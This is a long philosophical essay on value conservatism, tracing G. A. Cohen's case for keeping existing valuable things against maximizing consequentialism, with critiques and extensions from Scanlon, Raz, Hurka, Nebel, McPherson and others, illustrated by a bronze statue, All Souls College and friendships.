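# Keeping existing valuable things when something better could replace them

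## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Value conservatism is the view in moral philosophy that we have a reason to keep existing valuable things even when something of equal or greater value could replace them. Its best-known defender is G. A. Cohen (1941–2009), a political philosopher at Oxford. T. M. Scanlon, Joseph Raz and Elizabeth Anderson have argued for the related claim that valuing a thing is often not about producing more value. The debate began with artworks, buildings, colleges and friendships, and now includes the future of humanity.

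In the simplest case, a sculptor offers to melt down a fine bronze statue and cast a slightly finer one from the same metal. There is no other bronze, so only one of the two can exist. Suppose nobody owns the old statue or is fond of it, it commemorates nothing, the work costs nothing, and the sculptor is sure to succeed. Suppose also that the old statue has a value of 100 and the new one would have a value of 101. Should the sculptor go ahead?

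A maximizing consequentialist has to answer yes. *Maximizing consequentialism* is the view that an action is permissible if and only if no alternative has consequences that yield more total value, a formulation that *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism* (Sass 2021) borrows from Peter Vallentyne. Melting the statue yields 101 and keeping it yields 100, so keeping it is wrong. Keeping it would still be wrong if the new statue were worth only 100.01. If the two statues were worth exactly the same, the sculptor could permissibly do either.

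Many people balk at such single-minded maximizing. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, calls the intuition against it nearly undeniable and observes that almost everyone shows some loyalty to what they already have. This is mainly evidence about human psychology. As Quigley grants, explaining why people cling to things does not settle whether they should try to overcome that attachment.

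People who object to the replacement may also be counting sources of value that the example left out. Real statues have admirers and a past, and Sass points out that a consequentialist can count historical significance as part of a thing's value. Many old things are then worth more than their replacements, and the maximizer keeps them too. So the figures of 100 and 101 have to include everything that makes either statue valuable. Someone who still wants to keep the old statue agrees with the maximizer about how much each one is worth but disagrees about what to do.

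### Terms

A *bearer of value* is the particular thing that is valuable, as distinct from the value it has. The old bronze is a bearer, and its beauty is the value it bears. If the sculptor melts it, the total value goes up by one, but the bearer is permanently lost.

*Instrumental value* is value that a thing has only as a means to something else. Money is the clearest example. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, imagines two strangers who end up with each other's ten-dollar bills, and neither has anything to regret.

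*Final value* is value that a thing has for its own sake and not for what it leads to. Cohen called this "intrinsic" value, which suggests that the value must lie in the thing's internal features. Nebel thinks this is too narrow. His counterexample is a dress that belonged to Princess Diana, which may be valuable for its own sake because of who wore it, even though a seamstress could copy every thread. Final value can therefore depend on a thing's relations and history as well as its internal features. A thing can also have both final and instrumental value. In Sass's example, a constitution may embody a nation's ideals and also help to produce good government. Value conservatism concerns only final value, so it gives no reason to keep a worse hammer when a better one is available.

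*Replacement* means destroying or transforming a valuable thing so that another can exist in its place. Melting the statue is replacement, and so is gutting a library to turn it into a hotel. Putting a second statue on an empty plinth is not replacement, because nothing valuable has to be destroyed or transformed to make room for it.

A *pro tanto reason* is a reason that has some weight but that other reasons can outweigh. A promise to meet a friend for lunch is a reason to go, and it remains one even when an injured stranger's need for a lift to hospital outweighs it.

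Value conservatism is a claim about pro tanto reasons, which other reasons can outweigh. Cohen said that the disposition to conserve holds only "within limits". A painter may destroy one canvas in the course of making a better one, and a city may pull down a historic building that has become a fire trap. Such a reason can still change what someone should do. Suppose the sculptor has a reason to spare the old statue that goes beyond its 100 units of value, and this extra reason weighs as much as 5 units. Then the sculptor should refuse to melt it for a statue worth 101 or 104, but should agree for one worth 106. The value conservative and the maximizer disagree only when the new statue is worth between 100 and 105 units, and how wide that range should be remains to be argued.

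### From happy lives to artworks and friendships

Philosophers first encountered the problem of replacement when thinking about lives. Classical utilitarians hold that only happiness is good for its own sake and that one ought to produce as much of it as possible. Nebel notes that, on this view, morality can require someone to end a worthwhile life in order to create a new one.

Early in the twentieth century, Hastings Rashdall and G. E. Moore kept the utilitarian aim of maximizing the good but counted more things as good. Rashdall named this view "ideal utilitarianism". *Rashdall, Hastings* (Skelton 2016) lists his goods as virtue, intellectual activity, affection and pleasure. Moore ranked personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty highest. In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), he wrote that only the aim of having as much of these as possible could justify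 any public or private duty.

The more kinds of things a theory counts as good, the more things it can require people to replace. If loving relationships are good and one must produce the most good, then a person should drop a good friend whenever doing so makes a somewhat better friendship possible. Nebel concludes that ideal utilitarians seem committed to this, and to destroying beautiful works of art whenever doing so makes somewhat better ones possible.

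They could reply that smashing a beautiful thing is vicious, and that vice makes the world worse. Nebel answers that it is hard to see why the act should count as vicious when the person's motive is to bring about more good. Moore's view allows another reply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, he wanted people in practice to follow general rules, such as the rule against killing, even when breaking one seemed sure to do more good. That would spare a great many lives, but only because following the rules does more good in the long run, and the people spared would have no claim of their own beyond that. Moore also thought the mere existence of a beautiful object was worth almost nothing compared with someone's enjoyment of it, so for him the choice about the statue would depend mainly on which bronze gave people the better experience.

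Moore at first took the maximizing principle to be true by definition, because he thought "duty" just meant whatever would cause the most good to exist. Bertrand Russell objected that one can know an act would have the best results and still sensibly ask why one should do it. Moore gave up the definition and declared in his later *Ethics* that the principle was self-evident. Skelton's earlier *Ideal Utilitarianism* (2011) finds neither argument robust. If the principle rests only on seeming obvious, it is vulnerable to cases in which it stops seeming so, and the statue is meant to be such a case.

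### Cohen's essay

According to Michael Otsuka's *Editor’s Preface* to the book in which the essay later appeared, Cohen was prompted to write down the case for conservatism by a dispute at All Souls, his Oxford college, over a proposal to accept money from outside sources. By November 2007 a draft was circulating under the title "A Truth in Conservatism: rescuing conservatism from the conservatives". In *The Truth in Conservatism*, a post on the group blog Crooked Timber, Harry Brighouse (2007) recommended it to readers as material for Thanksgiving conversation.

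Brighouse's one complaint was that Cohen had declined to say how heavily his conservative consideration should weigh against others. Cohen's reason was that philosophers care more about which ingredients go into the cake than about the proportions. Brighouse replied that the relative weight of values is itself a philosophical question, and that people who have to act will want help with it. In the comments, the philosopher Thomas Hurka said that philosophers do compare values in a general way but may be no better than anyone else at exact comparisons. Brighouse's point matters to anyone deciding about an actual statue, because a reason of unknown weight can't settle the decision when there are opposing reasons.

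Cohen discussed the paper at a workshop on Scanlon's work in October 2008. *Cohen-Conservatism revisited* (2008), a blog report of the day, also says that the utilitarian Peter Singer doubted that the intuitions show anything more than human bias. In March 2009 Cohen sent the essay to the editors of *Reasons and Recognition*, a volume in Scanlon's honour. He died that August, and the volume came out in 2011. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) summarizes the essay's central idea, which is that one can value something as the particular valuable thing it is, and not only for the value in it.

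That volume does not mention All Souls. Friends or colleagues had persuaded Cohen that critics would mock him for defending his own privileged surroundings, so he replaced All Souls with a fictional liberal arts college and cut a short section called "Identity and Tradition". Otsuka restored the references to All Souls and the missing section when he edited the 2012 collection *Finding Oneself in the Other*, remarking that he was preserving a thing of value that might otherwise be lost.

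The title refers to conserving valuable things, not to party politics. Cohen did not want to conserve injustice, because it isn't valuable. He grew up in a working-class communist family in Montreal, argued for socialism all his life and, as Otsuka says, remained adamantly opposed to the British Conservative Party. In support of his view, he cited Marx's remark that revolution was needed to save the fruits of civilization from capitalism, though he admitted that Marx may have had productive capacity in mind rather than paintings or colleges.

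In *The Personal, the Political, and the Intellectual*, Eaton (2013) mocked Cohen by observing that a professor with ample panelled rooms and a light teaching load might well be against change. That has no bearing on whether Cohen was right. Eaton's more serious objection is that Cohen does not recognize how much of what exists has injustice built into it. If an old college's endowment is unjust, and the college could not go on as it is without it, nobody can both keep what is valuable and get rid of what is unjust. Somebody then has to say whether preserving the college or ending the injustice matters more.

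### The statue, the college and humanity

The statue is the clearest test of the view because a statue has no feelings or wishes. That also makes the case very different from most decisions people face.

A college's members reform it one vote at a time. Nebel imagines All Souls College accepting outside money, admitting undergraduates, hosting kindergarten birthday parties and becoming a Christian rock label. At some point in that series, the old buildings house a different institution, but it is hard to say which vote replaced the original. The members are also attached to the college, and some of its odder traditions may be good for morale. Sass notes that this benefit, added to the value the traditions have for their own sake as part of the college's history, might justify keeping them on ordinary consequentialist grounds.

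The largest case is humanity itself. Suppose engineers could build artificial minds that are happier, wiser and more capable than any human being. Successionists think it would be good or acceptable for such minds to replace humanity. Here the bearers of value are people, who have their own lives and their own views about the proposal, and the people judging it are among those who would be replaced. Most of what is wrong with killing people has nothing to do with conserving valuable things, so a value conservative has to show what value conservatism adds to the shared view that murder is wrong.

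### Six questions about a proposal to replace

Someone judging such a proposal has six questions to answer. Their order matters because an early answer can end the inquiry. If a thing is only a tool, for example, the better tool should replace it. The last question is whether both things can be had, which would remove the need to choose. It comes last because nobody can tell whether an arrangement keeps the old thing without first knowing what about it had to be kept.

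1. How do people value the thing: as a means, for the value in it, as the particular thing it is, or because of its relation to them?
2. What response does its value call for? One may have to produce more of that value, or to protect the thing that has it. If protection is called for, does the reason depend on the thing's existing, on someone's caring about it, or on what is good for the thing itself?
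3. What do its origin and history add to its value, and once those are in the total, does the bare fact that it exists still count in its favour?
4. Is the preference for keeping it only a bias towards the way things happen to be?
5. How much better must the replacement be?
6. Can both be had?

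## Cohen's reasons for keeping a valuable thing

People can care about a bronze statue in different ways. A scrap dealer wants the metal and would be just as happy with the same weight of old taps. A maximizing consequentialist cares about its beauty and would prefer a more beautiful statue. Someone else may care about this particular statue, so a finer one would not make up for losing it. The sculptor's daughter may care about it because her father made it, even if it is ugly.

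The dealer and the maximizer will both give up the statue for something better of the right sort. Cohen was interested in the other two attitudes, which he called particular valuing and personal valuing, and he added that people must accept some things as given. Each of these three gives a different reason against replacing a thing, and not everyone has all of these reasons. For example, a reason that only the sculptor's daughter has cannot explain why a stranger should also object.

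### Particular valuing

Cohen calls the central idea of his essay "particular valuing". Someone who values a statue in this way cares about the statue itself, though its beauty is what makes it worth caring about. Cohen opposes the view that bearers of value "matter only because of the value that they bear" and are therefore dispensable. Bader (2013), reviewing the collection *Finding Oneself in the Other*, takes rejecting that view to be Cohen's most fundamental aim.

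*Cohen-Conservatism revisited* quotes Cohen's example of a collector who has just bought a Tintoretto. The collector can sensibly say that he will value it until something better comes along. If he says that he will *cherish* it until something better comes along, he may be predicting correctly, but he has not decided to cherish it. Cohen concludes that if the collector later happily swaps it for a slightly better Picasso, he did not cherish it.

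Richard Chappell, the philosopher who wrote that blog report, explains Cohen's point as a difference between passing something up and giving it up. A museum with money for one painting can happily pass up the Tintoretto and buy the Picasso, but it might still have reason not to trade in a Tintoretto that already hangs on its wall. In the same way, someone might choose a better-paid job over one that would have brought more friends, yet refuse to give up an actual friend for the same money. Cohen was not saying that the Tintoretto is worth more than the Picasso, or that nobody can compare them.

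Everyone has this kind of reason, because it comes from the value of the thing and not from anyone's relation to it. Anyone who could destroy a good painting has a reason not to, even someone who has never seen it and doesn't much like it. This doesn't oblige everyone to treasure every good painting, which would be impossible.

### Personal valuing

Personal valuing does not require the thing to be any good. Quigley mentions Cohen's favourite pencil eraser, which Cohen did not think especially valuable. If someone had offered him another eraser with a small, pretty picture on it, he could reasonably have refused. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, give the example of a bride who keeps her wedding dress. She could buy a more beautiful dress, but it would not be the one she wore at her wedding.

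In *Existential Conservatism*, McPherson quotes Cohen's explanation that people need to belong to something and therefore need some things to belong to them. Only someone with the right relation to a thing has this reason for keeping it. A stranger who finds Cohen's eraser on a bench does not. If the stranger knows how Cohen feels about it, kindness is a reason to return it, but that reason concerns Cohen and would apply equally to his umbrella.

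Personal and particular valuing also lead to different attitudes to the past. After the 2008 workshop on Scanlon's work, Chappell suspected that Cohen would not mind if time travellers arranged for something better to exist from the start, in place of a thing people now cherish. *Cohen-Conservatism revisited* reports that Cohen thought only personal value gives people special reason to be glad that history turned out as it did. Parents can be glad that they had this child and not a cleverer one, but an admirer of the Tintoretto need not be glad that Tintoretto painted it instead of something better.

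Both reasons can apply to the same thing. Pugh and colleagues imagine a family with an old, arthritic dog called Jessie. A friend offers them a cuter, friendlier puppy that would be better at playing with the children, on the condition that they have Jessie put down. The family has a personal reason to refuse. If a dog has final value, a neighbour who has never met Jessie also has a reason to object. Asking people whether they would still object if they had never come across the thing can help show which reason they are relying on.

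### The statue as a vessel

A maximizer can easily accept personal valuing. Taking away the bride's dress would make her unhappy, and her unhappiness counts against taking it. Particular valuing is harder for a maximizer to accept, and Cohen's main argument defends it. The argument has the following steps.

1. Some particular things, such as a fine statue, have final value.
2. Someone who would swap the statue for any slightly better one cares about it only because it keeps up the total amount of beauty.
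3. Caring about a thing only for what it contributes to something else means treating it as having merely instrumental value.
4. The statue has final value, so this person has misjudged what kind of value it has.
5. Someone who judges it correctly has a reason to regret its destruction even when the total goes up, and so has a reason to keep it.

In the passage Nebel quotes, Cohen says that the person who happily makes the swap mistreats the old statue as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value". On this view, the maximizer doesn't mind which statue holds the value, just as people don't mind which bottle their wine comes in.

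This would plausibly be a mistake. Nebel supports that claim with the philosopher Robert Nozick's principle that we should treat everything as having the "profile of value" it has, which means getting right both what kind of value a thing has and how much. Nebel also compares the maximizer with Diotima, who argues in Plato's *Symposium* that one person's beauty is the same as another's, and that the proper thing to love is therefore beauty itself. Most people in love would think she had missed something.

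It is less clear that everyone who makes the swap has this attitude. In the comments on *Cohen-Conservatism revisited*, one reader objected that the example of the Tintoretto depended entirely on the word "happily". People often give up things they cherish for something better, but with great regret. Chappell asked in reply whether they would do so even for a marginal improvement. A maximizer can answer yes. The sculptor might weep over the old statue but still melt it and welcome the new one.

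Chappell (2015), in *Value receptacles*, answers the charge that utilitarians treat people as mere containers of well-being. He concedes that crude forms of utilitarianism do this, but proposes a "token-pluralistic" form. A token is an individual instance of something, and in this form each person's good matters separately instead of as a contribution to one total. A utilitarian of this kind can regret what one person loses even when another gains more. If the same is true of statues, the maximizing sculptor has not treated the old statue as a mere container of value, and Cohen needs another way to show that melting it is a mistake.

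Cohen could answer that regret is hardly regret if it never stops anyone from replacing something, even for a tiny gain. But the sculptor would also be sorry if the new statue were never made. So the answer works only if losing a particular statue matters more than failing to make one.

### Jill, who prefers making new paintings

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler invented a painter called Jill to show that caring about particular things does not entail a concern with preserving them. As Quigley describes her, Jill has no interest in maximizing the amount of artistic value in the world. She cares about particular paintings, but mostly about painting new ones, and she is not much concerned with preserving art. Quigley extends the example slightly by supposing that Jill destroys one of her own paintings to make another that she knows will be worse.

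Jill is not treating her paintings as vessels for value, since she has knowingly reduced the amount of value in the world. She makes none of the mistakes that Cohen attributes to the maximizer, but she is not a conservative. Caring about the bearers of value does not settle whether to care more about those that exist or those one could still create.

Cohen's argument was supposed to prove that a finished painting deserves better than to be scraped off for a new one, so a defender can't use that claim, even if it is true, as a premise to show that Jill makes a mistake. A more promising reply is that an unpainted picture doesn't exist yet, so Jill can't wrong it by leaving it unpainted, whereas she can mistreat the finished picture. This gives existing things a special position, but it doesn't explain why destroying one to make room for another counts as mistreating it. Nebel finds a similar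 gap in the argument through different reasoning.

Scheffler's example builds on one from the philosopher Anca Gheaus, which Cohen discussed in the essay. According to Quigley, Cohen saw that her point was serious but did not see that it undermined the conservative part of his proposal. He did make a large concession, saying that in a reworking of the essay he would relax the emphasis on particular valuable things "that now exist". He had already allowed, as Bader notes, that people can respect or abuse things that will exist only in the future. Without the emphasis on existing things, however, Cohen needs another way to distinguish a statue that the sculptor would destroy from one that he would merely not make.

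### All Souls College

Cohen's favourite example of something worth keeping was All Souls, an Oxford college with a number of rather insular traditions. Sass describes Cohen as defending its right to refuse at least some reforms that would bring it into line with modern research universities. Cohen objected that some reforms would leave Oxford with a different college. He did not claim that the reformed college would be worse, and it might well promote research better.

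Cohen accepted some change, but he wanted All Souls to remain "what (but not therefore exactly *as*) it is", as quoted by Pugh and colleagues. He meant its identity in a loose social and cultural sense, which has little to do with whether its name and legal charter stay the same. Pugh and colleagues point out that All Souls has acquired new buildings, plumbing and electricity over the centuries and is still recognizably the same college. They contrast these improvements with a modern glass tower in the middle of the main quad, which a conservative would deplore even if it were excellent architecture.

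This distinction is useful for judging reforms. A value conservative should favour mending a roof or installing a lift, because these changes keep the college going. A change counts as replacement only if it ends what was worth keeping, and deciding which changes do that requires knowing the institution well.

The college is weaker evidence for particular valuing than the statue is. Cohen was a fellow of All Souls, so he had a personal reason to keep it as well as any reason that everyone shares. For his argument to work, people with no connection to the college must also have a reason to keep it. Many people think they have such a reason to preserve old institutions they don't belong to, but they may be thinking of the members.

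### What conservatism costs and what it leaves out

Cohen admitted that his view is an "expensive taste" because, in the words Bader quotes, "conservatives sacrifice value in order not to sacrifice things that have value". If the sculptor keeps a statue worth 100 when he could have had one worth 104, the world is four units worse off. If All Souls turns down a reform that would have improved its research, some of that research never happens. Cohen's admission is more candid than the usual defence of old things, which is that they turn out to be more useful than they look.

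Pugh and colleagues point out that Cohen's view still makes a difference when an improvement is large enough to justify replacement. If Jessie is blind, deaf and in pain, the family may be right to have her put down and take the puppy, but they should mourn her. If they felt only delight at the puppy, they would have done the right thing without understanding what they had lost.

Particular valuing also does not cover mere tools, though personal valuing can still protect an old kettle that belonged to a grandmother. Some things with final value seem to be exceptions too. According to *Cohen-Conservatism revisited*, someone at the 2008 workshop suggested that a gardener does no harm by replacing a rosebush with another just as beautiful, but that replacing the whole garden is more of a loss. Cohen tried to explain away the judgment about the rosebush. It might have been better to accept it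 and look for what the garden has that the bush lacks.

Injustice is the exclusion that mattered most to Cohen. Pugh and colleagues report that he said justice always trumps the conservative bias. "Always" is a strong word here, because Cohen otherwise leaves open how to weigh reasons in the essay. His ranking also answers part of Eaton's complaint about old colleges, because it means an unjust endowment has to go even if the college can't survive without it.

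Some existing things are bad without being unjust. Bader asks whether Cohen should be biased against these, as he is biased in favour of existing good things, and shows that this would have absurd results. Suppose that an ugly tower block has a value of −10 and that its existence counts for another 2 units against it, making −12. Replacing it with an uglier block worth −11 then looks like an improvement. But once the new block exists, it counts as −13, so replacing it with a still uglier one worth −12 looks like an improvement too. The town keeps getting worse, although each replacement seems to make it better. Cohen can avoid this by giving extra weight only to existing good things, but Bader asks what justifies treating good and bad things differently. The most likely answer is that cherishing is a response to what is good, and that there is no corresponding response to what is bad.

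### Whether love is a good model for statues

Chappell's own objection to Cohen starts from people's bias towards the friends, partners and children they actually have. They would not wish for a world in which they had even better relationships with other people. Chappell thinks love distorts their preferences here, and that the distortion is fortunate but may not be strictly rational. He argues that Cohen turns this bias into a principle that applies to every valuable thing, including things that nobody loves.

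Cohen thought that every sane person has the conservative disposition to some degree. In a footnote that McPherson reproduces, Cohen cites Scheffler's remark that it is hard to see how people could have values if they had no impulse to conserve. This suggests the disposition is more than a quirk, but people mostly value things they know and use. Chappell can agree that valuing a thing normally includes wanting to keep it, and still deny that there is any reason to keep a thing no one values.

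The best test would be a valuable thing with no connection to anyone, and *Cohen-Conservatism revisited* describes two such cases. In the first, the things are so far away that no signal can ever pass between them and us. If God announced that he had replaced some of them with better ones, hardly anyone would feel regret, which suggests that a valuable thing's existence alone is not enough reason to keep it. In the second, scientists find an Antarctic lake that has been frozen over for millennia and could make its unique organisms more interesting by irradiating them. Chappell finds the idea of doing so repugnant, although nobody had any connection with the lake before. He wonders whether the interference itself creates the connection.

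If he is right, particular valuing covers less than Cohen claimed, but the practical difference is small. Anyone who can replace a thing must be able to reach it, and so is connected with it in this minimal way. The distant objects are a problem for Cohen's theory of why there is a reason to keep a valuable thing, but much less so for someone deciding what to do about the lake.

### Accepting some things as given

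Cohen said least about his remaining idea, which he thought "too deep to explore here". His example is a man who inspects his own body and replaces defective flesh, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial substitutes. Much of him is already artificial. Cohen called the scene ghastly, though Pugh and colleagues question whether it is. Every replacement is an improvement and the man has chosen each one, so Cohen must be objecting to the man's attitude. He thought it repugnant, and in the extreme case insane, to seek mastery over everything. He contrasted this attitude with that of Jesus in the garden of Gethsemane, who asks God to spare him and then accepts God's will.

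Everyone has this reason to live in a certain way, but it is not a reason to keep any particular thing. A person could accept a great deal about the world and still melt the statue.

McPherson develops the idea into what he calls existential conservatism, a general habit of looking for, appreciating and conserving what is good in the world as it is. He regards this as the basis of Cohen's other two reasons, since valuable things and people's attachments to them are both part of what is given. The given includes human nature, the natural world, inherited institutions and works of art. McPherson also wants to improve things, but he thinks people who look only to an ideal future will never feel at home in the world, because it will always fall short of the ideal.

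He also tries to explain why Cohen called the wish for universal mastery insane. If everything is open to change, nothing outside a person's own will can limit their choices. Those choices then stop seeming important, until there is no reason to want one thing more than another. This may be a good argument against someone who recognizes no value apart from his own wishes, but the maximizing sculptor thinks he is obliged to serve beauty whether he likes it or not. McPherson (2024) replies that nihilism still threatens anyone who thinks everything could potentially be replaced by something better. That is hard to believe of the sculptor, who goes to great trouble because he thinks it matters which statue exists.

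McPherson thinks that accepting the given also conflicts with Cohen's politics. Cohen was a luck egalitarian. He thought inequalities are unjust when they result from sheer luck, such as being born with more talent. McPherson sees this as a campaign against the given, and prefers the view that justice requires only that everyone have enough. Cohen could appeal to his rule that justice comes first, but much of what is given is a matter of luck, so that rule would leave people with much less to accept.

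The philosopher Nick Smyth makes the most direct attack on McPherson, arguing that McPherson wavers between two ideas. The "automatic" idea is that people should affirm the world as it is, which means affirming a lot that is bad. The "selective" idea is that they should affirm only what is actually valuable. Smyth doesn't object to the selective idea, but he thinks practically everyone already accepts it, so he can't see whom McPherson is arguing with.

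In his reply, McPherson rejects the automatic idea. He affirms the world as a whole despite the evil in it, and he says people can appreciate what exists while also trying to change it. He thinks appreciation has to come first because people need to know what is valuable before they can tell what to change. He says his opponents are people who see nothing in the given world that is valuable or that commands their loyalty.

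This answers the charge that he would have people accept everything, but it doesn't give the sculptor a reason to keep the old statue. The sculptor can appreciate it as fully as McPherson wants, correctly value it at 100, and still melt it down to make one worth 101. To rule this out, McPherson has to say that people owe loyalty to existing value even when something better could replace it. This repeats Cohen's claim about particular valuing, which Jill's case shows needs more support.

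Quigley reads the idea more plainly, as a point about contentment. Someone always ready to exchange a spouse for a slightly better one is likely to have a worse life than someone who isn't, even if most of the exchanges go well. So people have good reason to cultivate a moderate tendency to accept what they have, and a consequentialist can agree, because contented people are happier. This reading explains why it makes sense to stay loyal to a spouse, a house or a favourite eraser, but it gives no reason to spare a statue nobody is fond of, since nobody would be less contented if the sculptor melted it.

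## Whether the value calls for promotion or respect

The maximizing sculptor assumes that the only right response to beauty is to make sure the world has as much of it as possible. T. M. Scanlon argued against this assumption in the second chapter of *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). If he was right, the sculptor can't work out what to do just from knowing exactly how beautiful each statue is.

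### The teleological view

Scanlon called the view of value he criticized "teleological", or goal-based. Hurka (2006), in *Value and Friendship*, separates two claims in it. One is that value always belongs to states of affairs, which are ways the world might be. On this view, the state of affairs in which a fine statue stands in the square is good, and the statue is only part of it. The other is that the only proper response to value is to promote it, by bringing it into existence or keeping it in existence.

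Promotion therefore includes keeping things, so a teleologist has a reason to keep the old statue. But this is the same kind of reason as the one for making the new statue, and the sculptor only has to judge which is stronger.

People can hold a teleological view of value without being maximizing consequentialists. An egoist, who promotes only her own good, holds such a view, and so does a father who gives his own children's good more weight than other people's. A teleologist can even think it wrong to tell a lie that would do the most good, as long as she doesn't derive the wrongness from the value of anything. Philosophers call such a prohibition a *constraint*. The teleological view is harder to refute than utilitarianism because it leaves room for partiality and constraints.

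Scanlon thought the view that value calls for promotion was plausible for pleasure and pain. If headaches are bad, we should try to have fewer of them. He denied that the view was true of other goods, and his main example was friendship.

### Betraying one friend to gain several

Philosophers had used friendship to argue against consequentialism before Scanlon. *Consequentialism and Friendship* (Kapur 1991) bases its argument on "end friendships", in which one loves the friend as an end and not mainly as a means to amusement or a better job. Scanlon used friendship to argue against the broader view that value calls only for promotion.

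Someone who values friendship will want to keep her friends and make new ones, and she may encourage friendships among other people. Scanlon agreed that this is part of valuing friendship, but he thought she would see reasons, first of all, to be a good friend, which means being loyal, caring how her friends are doing, keeping in touch and spending time with them. If she betrayed one friend to gain several new ones, or so that other people could have more friends, we would not say that this showed how much she valued friendship.

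Scanlon concluded that valuing something means seeing reasons for various attitudes and actions towards it, and that these vary with the thing. Suikkanen, in *Buck-Passing Accounts of Value*, suggests that valuing classical music may require a disposition to listen with concentration, while valuing football seems to involve watching less reflectively and more physically. Understanding a thing's value therefore includes knowing how to value it, which the sculptor can't learn from a figure such as 101.

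Scanlon combined this with a "buck-passing" account of value, on which to call a thing valuable is to say that it has other properties that give people reasons to treat it in certain ways. A quiet hotel and a clean beach are reasons to like a resort, and the fact that the resort is good is not a further reason. Adams (2001), in *Scanlon's Contractualism*, wonders whether this is backwards, since the reasons to be a loyal friend seem to be good ones because friendship is valuable.

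The sculptor can't avoid the dispute by taking Adams's side, because the dispute is over the right response to value and arises whichever account of value is correct. Adams agrees with Scanlon that understanding a thing's value often involves knowing how to value it. Suikkanen also points out that someone who rejects buck-passing can still think people should protect long-lasting goods such as friendships instead of maximizing them.

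### A teleological account of friendship

Hurka thinks the teleological view may well be false, but he denies that friendship can show this. He gives an account of friendship, with three main features, that a teleologist can accept.

1. Friendship is a higher-level good. It consists largely of attitudes to other good and bad things in a friend's life, such as wanting her to be happy, working for her success and being sorry when she is in pain. Hurka takes from Moore the idea that loving something good is itself good.
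2. A friend's happiness has *agent-relative* value, which means that it is worth more from her friend's point of view than a stranger's happiness is. The friendship can't be what makes it worth more, or the account would go round in a circle. Hurka finds the source in a shared history of doing good together, and perhaps of suffering together.
3. An attitude is worth less than the thing it is about. Wanting a friend to succeed is good, but her success is better. In the same way, Moore thought that one person's pain together with another's compassion was worse than no pain and no compassion.

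A numerical example shows how these features work together. Hurka suggests that an attitude might be worth a fixed fraction of its object's value, say a quarter. Suppose that, from Ruth's point of view, a year of happiness is worth 20 for a stranger and 40 for her old friend Ann, because of their history. Ruth's concern for Ann's happiness that year is then worth 10. The same concern for a new acquaintance would be worth only 5, because they have no history yet. If betraying Ann would ruin Ann's year and end the friendship, 50 would be lost, and two new friendships would add only 10. A teleologist can therefore tell Ruth to stay loyal.

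The same reasoning applies if Ruth could betray Ann to help strangers become friends, because the strangers' happiness also counts for less from her point of view. Hurka adds that a person's own attitudes may matter more from her point of view than similar attitudes in other people, just as people should feel more shame at their own vices than regret at someone else's.

Hurka's account also explains why a friend's happiness usually comes before the friendship. At the end of *A Tale of Two Cities*, Sydney Carton goes to the guillotine in place of the man Lucie loves, which secures her happiness but means Carton can't go on loving her. On Hurka's account, Carton is right to do this because her happiness is a greater good than his love for it.

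Scanlon may have meant that some ways of treating a friend, such as lying to her, are wrong even when they would do her good. A teleologist can reply that lying is wrong because of a constraint that does not come from value, and that this constraint is stronger between friends. Being especially unwilling to lie to a friend is then another attitude appropriate to friendship, and so part of what makes the friendship good.

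Someone might object that this gets the order wrong. Scanlon sometimes wrote as if Ruth's reasons to help Ann followed from the value of their friendship. Hurka starts with the reasons to help Ann and defines friendship as a response to them, and he thinks this order is better. If Ann is in pain, a good friend mainly wants the pain to stop. A friend who thinks mainly about the friendship is being self-indulgent, like a benevolent person who cares most about his own benevolence.

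### Friendships between strangers

This answers Scanlon's example well, but it makes loyalty depend on how many new friendships a betrayal would bring. With the figures above, eleven new friendships would be worth 55, so Ruth should betray Ann to get them unless a constraint forbids it. Hurka accepts that the priority of present friends is not absolute, and notes that people sometimes reasonably leave one relationship in the hope of a much better one. Many people would still say that eleven new friends are no better an excuse for betrayal than two. A teleologist can agree only by relying on the constraint, which on her view has nothing to do with the value of friendship.

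The reply also doesn't apply to the statue, because what makes Ann hard to replace is her history with Ruth, and nobody has a history with the sculptor's old bronze. In Cohen's terms, Hurka has shown how a teleologist can make sense of personal valuing, but not how she can make sense of particular valuing. Scanlon's example doesn't support particular valuing either, because Ruth is loyal to *her* friend. A test for the statue would have to leave such attachments out.

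Hurka gives the example of someone who could break up a friendship between two strangers, with the result that more friendships would form among other strangers. Some people will think it wrong to break up the friendship, and will say that the value of friendship calls for respect as well as promotion, where respect means not destroying a friendship even to produce more friendship elsewhere. That explanation is incompatible with the teleological view.

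He also describes an "attractive alternative" to the teleological view, on which we have a reason to promote value and a separate, stronger reason not to destroy it. If knowledge is valuable, we have some reason to spread it by telling people useful things, and a stronger reason not to destroy it by lying to them. If free choice is valuable, we have some reason to give people more options, and a stronger reason not to take options away through coercion. On this view, the values that make teaching and opportunity good also explain why lying and coercion are wrong, while a teleologist has to add those prohibitions separately.

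On this version, value can still belong to states of affairs. So a person can reject the sculptor's reasoning without accepting Cohen's claim that the bronze matters for more than the beauty it contains. They only need to think that destroying beauty is worse than failing to create the same amount.

### Respecting things and engaging with them

Raz's *Value, Respect, and Attachment* (2001) works out the idea of respect in more detail, distinguishing respecting what is valuable from engaging with it. One engages with a novel by reading it and with a mountain by climbing it. Nobody could engage with everything of value, and nobody has to, but everyone must respect it. Raz allows that a person may have little time for Picasso, but insists that no one should destroy Picasso's paintings or treat them as if they had no aesthetic value (quoted in Matthes 2015, *Impersonal Value, Universal Value,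 and the Scope of Cultural Heritage*).

Both requirements leave people free to have their own tastes. Scheffler, whom Matthes also quotes, regards folk dancing, bird-watching and the study of Bulgarian history as valuable but does not value them himself. Raz makes a similar point in Richard Marshall's interview with him, *from normativity to responsibility etc*. He supposes that he has strong legs and weak arms, so that some sports appeal to him more than others, and asks whether he must therefore think the others inferior.

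Raz wanted to explain why failing to do what one has most reason to do is wrong in some cases and only silly in others. If he has better reason to see the new Tarantino film tonight than to do anything else, staying at home may be lazy or unwise, but it isn't wrong. He would only be passing up a chance to engage with something valuable, whereas burning the only print would fail to respect it.

Raz's distinction between engaging with value and respecting it helps Cohen's defenders explain why Jill the painter mistreats a picture by scraping it off but not by leaving one unpainted. On Raz's view, painting is one way of engaging with artistic value, and engagement is optional, so Jill may leave any number of pictures unpainted. But she must respect existing pictures, so she isn't free to destroy them as she likes. Similarly, the sculptor has an optional reason to make the new statue and a duty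 not to treat the old one as if its beauty didn't matter.

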